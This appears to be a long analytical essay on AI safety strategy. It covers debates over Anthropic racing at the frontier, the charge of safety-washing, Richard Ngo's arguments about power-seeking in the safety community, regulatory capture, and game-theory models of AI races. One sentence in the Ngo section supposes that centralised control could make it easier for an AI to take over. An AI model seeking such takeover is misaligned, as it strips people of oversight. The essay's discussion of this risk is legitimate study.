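Much of the case concerns what these people did before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2019 an enlarged GPT-2 helped persuade Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft, to support a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Microsoft then supplied a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, when a few dozen was considered a lot for training a model. Amodei wanted to use all the chips at once for GPT-3. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he thought a long lead would give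 OpenAI time to make its models safe before releasing them.

OpenAI soon turned GPT-3 into a commercial product, which Amodei had not intended. This seems to me the most instructive part of the story, because the plan to get ahead and then be careful failed the first time it was tried.

OpenAI had the lead, but the people who wanted to use it for safety did not control the company. Founding their own company was a way to gain control over such decisions, although investors and competitors still limit what its leaders can do.

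The post's author also disputes the premise that somebody else would have built the technology anyway. Google's leaders and Chinese investors held back until ChatGPT had shown that there was a market, and the author guesses that OpenAI brought such a product forward by at least a few years. The evidence that nobody else was about to release one is fairly good, but it doesn't show that nobody would have done so later. Several companies can now build frontier models, so the premise is much stronger than it was in 2019, partly because of what Amodei's team did. Anthropic therefore has a better reason to stay at the frontier now than its founders had for helping to create the race.

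Anthropic's aims have also changed. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. The next month the press obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Some supporters had thought the company was promising not to push the frontier, but employees later told one LessWrong user that it had never explicitly committed to this. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

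An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. He said he would have quit years earlier if he had agreed with the post, but that he did not have time to go through the details. An early investor responded to a different part of the charge, arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without backers who cared about safety, Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start. He is probably right about the money, but he was less sure whether investors like him had helped with early recruitment by making the company look trustworthy.

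### Whether safety talk is a cover for racing

Some critics go further and say that talk of safety makes racing respectable. Connor Leahy and Gabe made this argument soon after Anthropic's first scaling policy appeared. Leahy had co-founded an AI company, Conjecture, and had argued publicly against building ever larger models. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly endorsed scaling policies because these seemed more achievable. Politicians and investors then told them that theirs was a minority view and that there was an acceptable way to keep going. Leahy and Gabe called this "safety-washing" and the people who did it liars.

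A commenter replied that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. Somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 can ask for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference. Others suspected that many of the accused did not believe that AI development should stop. Both replies are fair, but neither fully answers the complaint about candour. One commenter noted that Amodei had implied in a podcast that the chance of disaster was between 10 and 25%, but had not mentioned this in his Senate testimony. Legislators would want to know that estimate when deciding how strictly to regulate a company.

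A company's sincerity is easier to test by what it gives up. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The most striking was to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable class of models at the time. Anthropic had the first of them in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Amodei also cited the company's support for a California safety law and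 its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms.

These sacrifices are hard to explain if safety is only a marketing device. Mowshowitz agrees that they were real sacrifices and does not think any of them was a scheme, though he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled three of Calvin's nine items better and described the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business. But that spending worries people who think Anthropic is speeding up the race, which a company can do even if it is sincere about safety.

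Two former employees describe how this might happen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Zarkesh, whose account is more detailed and more sympathetic, says that people at Anthropic believe their company is likelier than others to do good, so keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromises that protect its position become easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of OpenAI, because trusting their rivals would make their own speed harder to defend. Zarkesh recognised this reasoning only after leaving. If Zarkesh is right, the belief that draws people to Anthropic also makes it harder for the company to cooperate with others.

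### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It ends by saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calling on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". In 2023, Amodei had signed the same organisation's warning about extinction. More than 1,000 people signed the new statement within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #86*). The share sale went ahead and raised over $81 billion, the most of any stock market launch.

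*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges that the organisers made against Anthropic. They said the company warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, weakened its safety policy by dropping its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, but wrong that it did so "quietly." Anthropic published the new policy, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained to Time why it no longer made sense to promise to stop alone. The complaint about lobbying partly concerns Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional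 offices that wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that a company normally circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he considered unacceptable.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tegmark, the leaders of PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories disagree on almost everything but all see the danger in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The range of signatories is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but poor evidence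 about what the company should do instead, since Verdon and PauseAI can hardly want the same thing. The statement singles out Anthropic for trading on a reputation for safety while racing like its rivals, but does not claim that other companies are safer.

### If Anthropic left the frontier

Anthropic's main reply to demands that it hold back is that other developers would carry on. In its 2026 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company warns that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the responsible ones would no longer be able to do safety research. One LessWrong commenter made a similar argument about individual researchers, saying that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on capabilities, the main effect is to leave that work to people who care less about the danger, and any delay is small by comparison.

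If Anthropic left the frontier, the resulting delay would depend on how far ahead it is and how much it speeds up its rivals. If they are a few months behind and would keep the same pace without it, the delay would be a few months at most, but it would be longer if they are hurrying because of Anthropic. Its departure could also weaken its rivals' good behaviour, depending on how much of that they owe to Anthropic's example, though OpenAI's recent steps suggest that some of it would survive.

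But many of the critics are not asking Anthropic to close. Zarkesh thinks it is in an extraordinary position to do good if it learns to trust its competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admits he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do so more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Replying that rivals would carry on does not answer him, because that is the circumstance he wants Anthropic to change. Amodei's call for a law to slow all frontier developers is a better answer, provided that Anthropic would support such a law even if it meant losing the lead.

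## Richard Ngo's case for seeking less control over others

Anthropic's strategy depends on influencing its rivals, and most plans for slowing AI depend on influencing everybody who builds it. Richard Ngo thinks people who worry about AI underestimate the drawbacks, for them, of gathering that much influence. He argued this in July 2024, while working at OpenAI, in a LessWrong post called *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He mainly wanted to draw attention to a pattern and did not insist on any particular response to it.

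### Three claims about power

Ngo begins by claiming that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. The definition leaves motives out. A charity that raises money to cure a disease and one whose director wants to be important both end up with more money, and outsiders can't easily tell which is which. His examples from AI safety are:

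- raising a lot of money
- gaining influence in governments and companies
- trying to control how AI systems' values are shaped
- favouring people who already worry about AI for jobs and grants
- keeping research and model weights from being released
- recruiting university and high-school students

Ngo grants that nobody can achieve anything without seeking some power, but he thinks this community seeks more of it than most advocacy groups do. Many of its members are consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and power helps with almost any result. Many also feel strong urgency and expect the rest of the world to act too late. The community has also focused on elites with similar motivations, partly because it is young and the risks it worries about are abstract.

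Ngo also claims that the world has strong defences against people who gather power, whatever their reasons. Even when people hear a good argument for a policy, they often look at who would gain power from it before they decide. Ngo thinks this habit is useful because those who want power can usually produce a good argument for having it. As examples of backlash, he cites critics' attacks on decisions not to release models publicly and on the movement's reliance on billionaires' money. Some journalists wrote about AI safety as if it were a conspiracy, and researchers in the neighbouring field of AI ethics asked whose values the machines would be aligned to. An accelerationist movement also formed around open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify.

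Ngo thinks people should sometimes accept backlash, since avoiding bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity would. But he thinks damage to a group's reputation accumulates, and that a feeling of "us vs them" makes it harder for either side to work out what is true.

Finally, he expects power-seeking strategies to become riskier as AI becomes more important. People who took AI seriously early can turn their money and contacts into much greater power later. But once others realise how valuable control over AI is, they will fight for it too, and some will be extremely good at winning. A group that depends on getting the right people into power could then gain a great deal or lose badly.

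### What he would do instead

In the 2024 post, Ngo suggests putting more effort into legitimacy, by informing the public or by designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also suggests caring more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He reasons that nearly everyone faces displacement by advanced AI, so people in power will come to take it seriously as its capabilities and risks become obvious. They will then need to be able to respond sensibly to confusing and stressful events.

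Ngo later added a third suggestion, which he thought might be the most important in practice. He warned people against seeing it as their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Unreasonable people might wreck any plan, so anyone who wants a guarantee of success has a reason to control others. When those others resist, the situation looks worse, and the planner seeks still more control. Ngo makes an exception for the US president, "and maybe not even then". He says everyone else should make contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates.

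A cooperative strategy, in Ngo's sense, is one that avoids gathering control over other people. An agreement among developers to go slower can conflict with this. Suppose three leading companies agree to slow down, write a rule limiting how fast anyone may train more capable models, and persuade the government to impose it on the whole industry. The three are cooperating with one another, because each gives up speed on condition that the others do. But a smaller company that had no part in the agreement must now obey a rule written by its largest competitors. That makes the plan uncooperative in Ngo's sense, even if the rule is wise and the three companies mean well.

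Grace's argument that caution is cooperative, because it also serves AI researchers' interests, doesn't resolve this conflict. A policy can serve people's interests and still take a decision away from them. Ngo said in the comments that most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking, because they would make AI safety people the judges of which models are allowed. He thought supporters of these proposals may have missed this drawback, but he did not conclude that all of the proposals are bad ideas.

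### Objections to the post

Several commenters thought Ngo was badly placed to give this advice. One argued that OpenAI, Ngo's employer, was trying to gain more power than any group in history, and would probably benefit if the AI safety community had little influence. Another said that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from gaining that power. Ngo did not at first mention his employer in the post, but added a disclosure after readers complained. He also wrote in the post that big companies, especially AI companies, seek power too, but that most people already take this into account.

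Since leaving OpenAI, where he worked from 2021 to 2024, Ngo has provided better evidence for this objection than the commenters had. In a September 2026 statement he said that fear of offending OpenAI's executives had governed many of his actions there, and that he had often made excuses for the company. So his job may well have influenced which power-seekers he wrote about. It probably doesn't explain the whole argument, because he has remained suspicious of power since he left and now judges the companies much more harshly.

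Another commenter doubted that AI safety seeks more power than other movements, and named the Sierra Club and the Fabian Society among groups that might seek as much. Reorganising all of society around ecological sustainability is a larger ambition than getting AI companies to have managers who understand alignment. Ngo replied that he had said "most" advocacy groups, not all, and that he wasn't certain. Neither had measured this, so the comparison is an impression. But the rest of Ngo's argument doesn't depend on it, since a movement can provoke resistance without being unusually ambitious.

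Some readers objected to treating AI safety as one group. One ran an organisation that a major AI safety funder refused to support, and he did not think his organisation and the funder shared a base of power. Ngo compared him to an Episcopalian who tells a Muslim neighbour that he has little to do with the Baptists. The differences are real, but outsiders see people who share many goals and often campaign for the same policies.

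A more serious difficulty is that power-seeking may not have caused the backlash. A commenter on the post observed that environmentalists were always going to face opposition because they wanted polluters to pay for pollution. Similarly, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible would presumably oppose restrictions on it whoever proposed them. Ngo replied that accelerationists had been scattered anonymous accounts until AI safety advocates gave them an enemy by attacking open-source AI. He had seen accelerationist flags with the slogan "come and take it", referring to the chips used for AI. He also knew principled libertarians who had moved towards the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. His account of how the movement became organised is plausible, but the libertarians may simply have disliked the bill. To separate the two explanations, one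 would need to see how people react when somebody with no power to gain proposes the same restriction.

Another objection was that building legitimacy is itself a way to gain power. If people believe whatever a group tells them about AI, the group can influence what they do about it. Ngo replied that his remedies were ways to achieve one's goals with less power. A group that values competence tries less hard to get its own candidate into office, and a group that values legitimacy finds it harder to carry out its ideas when others disagree. This answers the objection as long as the group accepts losing some of those disagreements. A group that informs the public only to win support for a plan it has already chosen is still seeking power.

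But the commenter who had raised this objection also expected Ngo's remedies to fail. He thought general competence was too low a bar, and that good outcomes would require something much closer to having the right people in power. Officials might understand some risks well but miss others, and then respond sensibly only to the ones they had noticed. Ngo suspected people who are very pessimistic about AI tend to overrate power-seeking, because biases so easily push human minds in that direction. The commenter said his own biases pushed the other way, and that he wanted any group that gained power to accept limits on how it could use that power.

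Much of the disagreement about Ngo's advice is over whether the wider world is likely to respond well, and in time, once it sees the danger. If it is, helping it see the danger is enough. But if the response is likely to come too late, contributions that work only when others cooperate may achieve nothing, and Ngo shows only that the alternative has drawbacks, not that it is worse.

### Whether restraint can prevent polarisation

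A LessWrong reviewer later gave the post a score of zero but did not dispute its facts. The reviewer thought Ngo and many of his readers had greatly underestimated how hard it is to keep a prominent issue from dividing Americans by party. In the reviewer's view, AI safety will become more polarised as it becomes better known unless the United States changes its electoral system, for example by adopting proportional voting. Advocates would then face a trade-off, because it is hard to pass laws on a subject nobody cares about, but public attention brings partisan conflict.

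If this is right, seeking less power earns less goodwill than Ngo hoped, and informing the public, which he recommends, could make the conflict worse. But polarisation was not complete by late 2025, when Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The reviewer may also have set too high a standard, since advocates who can't prevent a partisan split might still affect how soon it comes and how bitter it is. Ngo's advice could help with that.

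### From backlash to capture

Ngo developed the argument in a talk to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and published it as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025). He divides the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three periods: working out ideas, founding organisations, and now affecting whole countries. A founder can take large gambles because a company that fails usually just closes, but someone who shapes national AI policy can do enormous harm. It is therefore no longer enough to aim for a big effect and hope that it is good.

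He thinks this calls for virtue ethics, meaning doing the right things for the right reasons. Rules against lying or fraud help people who run a company, but politics has few such clear lines, and people can do a lot of damage without crossing any. He particularly doesn't want people driven by guilt and a sense of "heroic responsibility" to be in charge of sensitive matters. This concern resembles his earlier warning about trying to ensure a good outcome.

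His main example of a movement going wrong is environmentalism. He claims that it caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that its opposition to golden rice, a genetically modified crop, was a catastrophe. He told his audience to take these claims only about 80% as strongly as he stated them. Even that is too strong for the claim about climate change, since fossil fuels were warming the planet before anyone campaigned against reactors. But his general point, that well-meaning people can do harm by holding a technology back, is a good one. Grace had also used nuclear power and genetically modified food as examples, but as evidence that societies can restrain a technology. Ngo could imagine AI safety making similar mistakes, such as slowing research into how AI systems work by blocking open-source models, or centralising control over AI in a way that makes it easier for an AI to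 take over.

By 2026 Ngo was more worried about what power had done to the AI safety community. In *What just happened?*, the first essay in a series, he argues that the community meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities but mostly did the opposite, while some of its members gained a lot of power. In the second, he says that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. He concludes that alignment researchers no longer have the moral right to seek power by appealing to their good intentions. He doesn't object to people who care about alignment having power, as long as they are honest about why they want it and have the integrity it requires.

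Ngo says that AI companies captured the safety community largely because its members were afraid to criticise them. While writing the essay, he looked up an old post on the subject and found that he had voted strongly against it, probably because he feared that the community would alienate OpenAI. When OpenAI's board tried to fire Altman, he says, several senior safety researchers pushed hard to bring him back because they were scared of losing their influence. Ngo gave this account in September 2026, after Paul Christiano, one of the most influential alignment researchers, announced that he was joining OpenAI's board. Ngo expected the appointment mainly to help the company deflect criticism. He resigned his membership of Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations, because Christiano's views influenced its strategy so much.

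In 2024, Ngo worried that outsiders would resist a movement that gathered power. His concern now is different. He thinks that people who get close to power start to protect their access to it, so the influence they hoped to use for safety ends up serving the company. His examples are persuasive partly because several are about him, but they come mostly from one participant's memory, and others may remember their motives differently.

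A commenter pointed out a problem with the strict standard of integrity Ngo proposes. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of courage, had an audience for his warnings because he had worked at OpenAI. Someone with even better judgement might never have joined, and then few people would have listened. The same is partly true of Ngo. He replied that he was mainly trying to improve the behaviour of a few leaders, since that makes it easier for others to follow. This doesn't solve the problem, because leaders also usually have to gain some prominence before they can give it up.

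*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the series, suggests that the community never had as much power as Ngo thinks. If safety-minded staff need to make up half of a company to win a dispute but make up only 5%, holding their leaders accountable won't be enough. The reply also defends trying to convince the US government to take advanced AI much more seriously, which Ngo now considers a mistake. Its author thinks this is one of the few ways to restrain a company such as Musk's xAI, which has little interest in following Anthropic's example. Ngo seems to have become more pessimistic about this approach, since in 2024 he expected decision-makers to behave better as they took AI more seriously.

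Ngo still says that pausing AI could be extremely good, but also that governments could easily do it in very bad ways and that almost nobody is thinking clearly about the difference. He considers justified trust between key actors, such as rival AI companies or the United States and China, the only goal in AI policy reliable enough to plan around. So he supports agreement among developers, provided that it rests on trust and doesn't become a way to control everyone else. He criticises the *AI 2040* scenario for treating a race as the default and trust as naive. The reply to his series counters that the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before they agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963. That history is discouraging, but it also suggests that rivals can make a useful agreement before they trust each other very much.

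### The charge of regulatory capture

The reaction to AI companies' proposals in 2025 and 2026 is a good test of Ngo's claim that people resist power-seeking whatever its motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was harming startups.

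Amodei answered that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies, as quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He added that some people see all regulation as capture and others see it as a limit on corporate power, and that the truth depends on what the regulation contains.

When the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead. In a post quoted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that the companies could most easily avoid superintelligence by agreeing among themselves not to make it. He rejected their request for an antitrust exemption and a government approval process. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that a few days later he suggested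 somebody had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In October he objected to Anthropic's draft bill, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. He expected that threshold to catch most of Silicon Valley eventually. But he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

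He repeated the charge against Amodei's November plan, arguing that compliance costs are fixed, so a large company with one family of models can absorb them, but they are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note in response that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain.

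Much of this fits Ngo's claim. Sacks didn't object to companies restraining themselves, but he did object when they asked for rules that would bind others. He also looked for a hidden motive behind the warnings, which is how Ngo says people react when someone seems to be gathering power. However, Sacks prefers to discipline companies through product liability, and would probably oppose an approval process no matter who suggested it. Similarly, *AI 2040* was written by people with no AI models to sell, but accelerationists attacked them anyway. Having less to gain may change what people are accused of more than it reduces opposition to their proposals.

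Dave Karpf's criticism is better evidence for Ngo. Karpf wants AI companies to face more regulation, so they might have expected him to be an ally, but he reacted almost exactly as Ngo predicted. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and that his September proposals sound appealing in the abstract. He objects that they all benefit Anthropic, which would help design the rules and already follows many of the practices it wants the government to require. He thinks letting the industry shape its own regulation is a mistake, even if its leaders mean well.

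Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government forces them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, many will apply for jobs at the company. If the company's own funders pay them competitive salaries, they are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed.

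Both men were responding to companies, and Ngo had said in 2024 that people already expected companies to seek power. Their criticism is therefore weaker evidence of how the public sees campaigners or independent researchers. But this difference may matter less now that AI companies make many of the best-known proposals for AI safety. By October, Curi (2026) was reporting in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington had begun to lose patience with the industry's leaders.

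The companies also could not have satisfied both critics by asking for less, because Karpf wants the government to have real power over them, while Sacks wants it to stay out of approving models. In November Amodei moved towards Karpf's position by calling for legal requirements and for government authority to block dangerous training, and Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too.

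## Whether developers are in a race at all

Ngo hopes for justified trust between rivals, while Amodei wants a law that binds them all. Whether trust could be enough depends on what a developer would gain by going ahead while the others held back. People who call AI an arms race usually assume that the developer would gain a lot, and would lose a lot by waiting while the others went ahead. If they are right, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. Even a developer that fully trusts its rivals to hold back would then have a reason to build.

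In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) doubts that AI developers are in a race. She grants that the point is hard to get across, because developers are plainly going fast and say that they are racing. But she is asking whether racing is in their interest, and she thinks going fast is not clearly good, even for someone purely selfish.

### Grace's three games

In her 2022 essay, Grace compares three small games in which two players decide at the same time whether to build. Each cell of the tables lists what player 1 gets, then what player 2 gets.

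In the arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds them while the other does not takes everything the other has, worth 10 units.

| Arms race | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 builds, player 1 loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. If player 2 holds back, player 1 gains 9 by building and nothing by holding back. Either way, player 1 does better by building, and so does player 2. Both therefore pay for weapons that give neither an advantage. This situation is called the prisoner's dilemma.

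In the suicide race, everyone loses all 10 units if anybody builds, and a builder still pays the cost of 1.

| Suicide race | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

If a developer is certain that powerful AI would kill everyone, building it is a mistake even from a selfish point of view, whether or not a rival is about to build it.

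Few people are that pessimistic, so Grace also mixes the two games. If anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed. If it isn't, the rules of the arms race apply. A player who builds alone gives up 1 to build, then has an equal chance of losing or gaining 10, for an average loss of 1. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 whether the disaster happens or the rival wins.

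| Mixed game, 50% chance of disaster | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race if it does not. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side would want to change its choice alone. Either both race or both hold back, and both sides prefer the second.

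### How the chance of disaster changes the game

Grace notes that the mixed game becomes the arms race when disaster is very unlikely and the suicide race when it is very likely. To find where these changes happen using her numbers, let *p* be the chance of disaster if anybody builds. A lone builder's expected payoff is −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*.

| Your payoff | The other builds | The other holds back |
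|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

If the other player holds back, building is the better choice only when 9 − 20*p* is above 0, so *p* must be below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better only when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so *p* must be below 0.9. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 0.45 and an assurance game when *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9. Above 0.9, neither player should build.

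An assurance game can still end in a race. Suppose you think the other player will build with probability *q*. Building then gives you *q*(−1 − 10*p*) + (1 − *q*)(9 − 20*p*) on average, and holding back gives you −10*q*. Building is better when *q* is greater than 2 − 0.9/*p*. If the chance of disaster, *p*, is 50%, that threshold is 20%, so you need to be at least 80% confident that the other player will hold back before you do the same. If the chance of disaster is 60%, you need to be only 50% confident.

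The remedy depends on which game the developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players may want an agreement, but each still gains by breaking it, so somebody has to punish cheating. When *p* is 20%, a player gains 5 by cheating while the other complies, so the penalty must be larger than 5. In an assurance game, nobody gains by cheating on a partner who complies, so each player needs good evidence that the other is complying. That evidence might come from outside evaluators or from public pledges by a rival's staff.

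The players may also disagree about *p*. Suppose one developer puts the chance of disaster at 60% and its rival puts it at 10%. The rival believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it will build whatever the other developer does. The worried developer would hold back with a partner that shared its estimate, but against this rival it expects to lose 7 by building and 10 by holding back, so it builds too. A single optimist is therefore enough to start the race, and convincing it of the danger could do more to prevent one than any assurance of the worried developer's good intentions.

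### How bad disaster is compared with losing

Grace made up her payoffs, and she points out that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the cost of some research. She also gives losing to a rival the same payoff as losing everything in a disaster. Both choices affect where the boundaries fall.

Suppose each developer loses 100 in a disaster instead of 10, and nothing else changes. A lone builder now gets 9 − 110*p*, so the prisoner's dilemma ends at about an 8% chance of disaster instead of 45%. The 90% boundary doesn't move, because you lose 100 whether you or your rival caused the disaster. The trust you need also changes a great deal. At a 50% chance of disaster, building is now the better choice only if you are at least 92% sure your rival will build.

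If a disaster is again a loss of 10 but the winner takes only 2 from the loser, the prisoner's dilemma again ends at a risk of about 8%, and above 50% nobody should build. These assumptions may describe two American companies with similar aims better than two hostile governments.

The LessWrong user Ikaxas, who teaches philosophy, worked out a similar result in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026). The post answers Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety, who had argued that the logic of nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. With AI, Ash argued, building and firing are the same act, and the loser can't retaliate. Ash concluded that an agreement would be unstable unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

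Ikaxas showed that the probability of doom at which the prisoner's dilemma ends depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If the two are equal, the dilemma does end at 50%. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, it ends at 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, it ends at 1%. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable. Ikaxas claims only that the incentives allow a stable agreement, and does not consider politics or personalities.

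One reader of the post on LessWrong suggested that winning could matter as much as extinction, because the winner might get to use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own values. That reader doubted that real decision-makers think this way, but added that the head of an AI company may expect superintelligence to cure ageing, so that building it soon could decide whether they themselves die. Ikaxas conceded that the heads of AI companies might well take this into account, although most government officials do not. This seems to me the best objection to the post. It means that holding back isn't worth zero to everybody, and that the people with the most influence over the decision may value speed unusually highly.

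Amodei's and Musk's estimates are also for AI in general. Each may think disaster is much less likely if his own company builds the AI, and his decision depends on the chance of disaster he assigns to his own project.

### When safety work helps the rival

Grace also made a spreadsheet in which each player divides its effort between capabilities and safety, rather than only choosing whether to build or hold back. More work on capabilities makes a player more likely to build human-level AI first. Each player's safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The spreadsheet calculates how likely each player is to win, how likely the result is to be safe, and how good each outcome would be.

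She chose one set of numbers to look like a clear case for racing:

- AI that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- Your opponent puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety.
- If you put everything into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50% to zero.
- If your opponent builds aligned AI, there is a 5% chance that it wastes the result, whereas you would always use it well.
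- Half of your safety work benefits your opponent.

Your best choice is still to put everything into safety. A rough calculation counts the best future as 1 and extinction as 0, and assumes that AI turns out well in the 86% of unaligned cases that Grace does not describe. If both players race, the average outcome is worth about 0.86 whoever wins. If you work only on safety, your opponent is sure to win but gets halfway to full safety, which raises the average to about 0.91. Your opponent wastes some of the benefits, but you are better off if they win with aligned AI than if you win without it.

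The most important assumption is that half of your safety work reaches the other side. If none did, working only on safety would also give about 0.86, and you would have given up the race with no benefit. Grace raises this problem herself, in an imagined conversation with a friend who says that nobody knows whether the other side will use one's research. A company that publishes a cheap technique for making models more reliable can expect rivals to adopt it, but not if the technique makes training five times slower.

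In a second version of the spreadsheet, players choose their speed, while the amount of alignment work is fixed in advance. Grace thinks neither version is very good. She concludes that going faster or slower can be better, depending on which plausible numbers are used, and that people's intuitions about which is right are unreliable.

### How competition erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much care competing teams would take if all of them were going to build AI. In their model, each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

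A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This could happen because a company may know its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, these effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The more teams there are and the more they dislike one another, the less care each takes.

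If *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk rises to 60%. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers it to 20%. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

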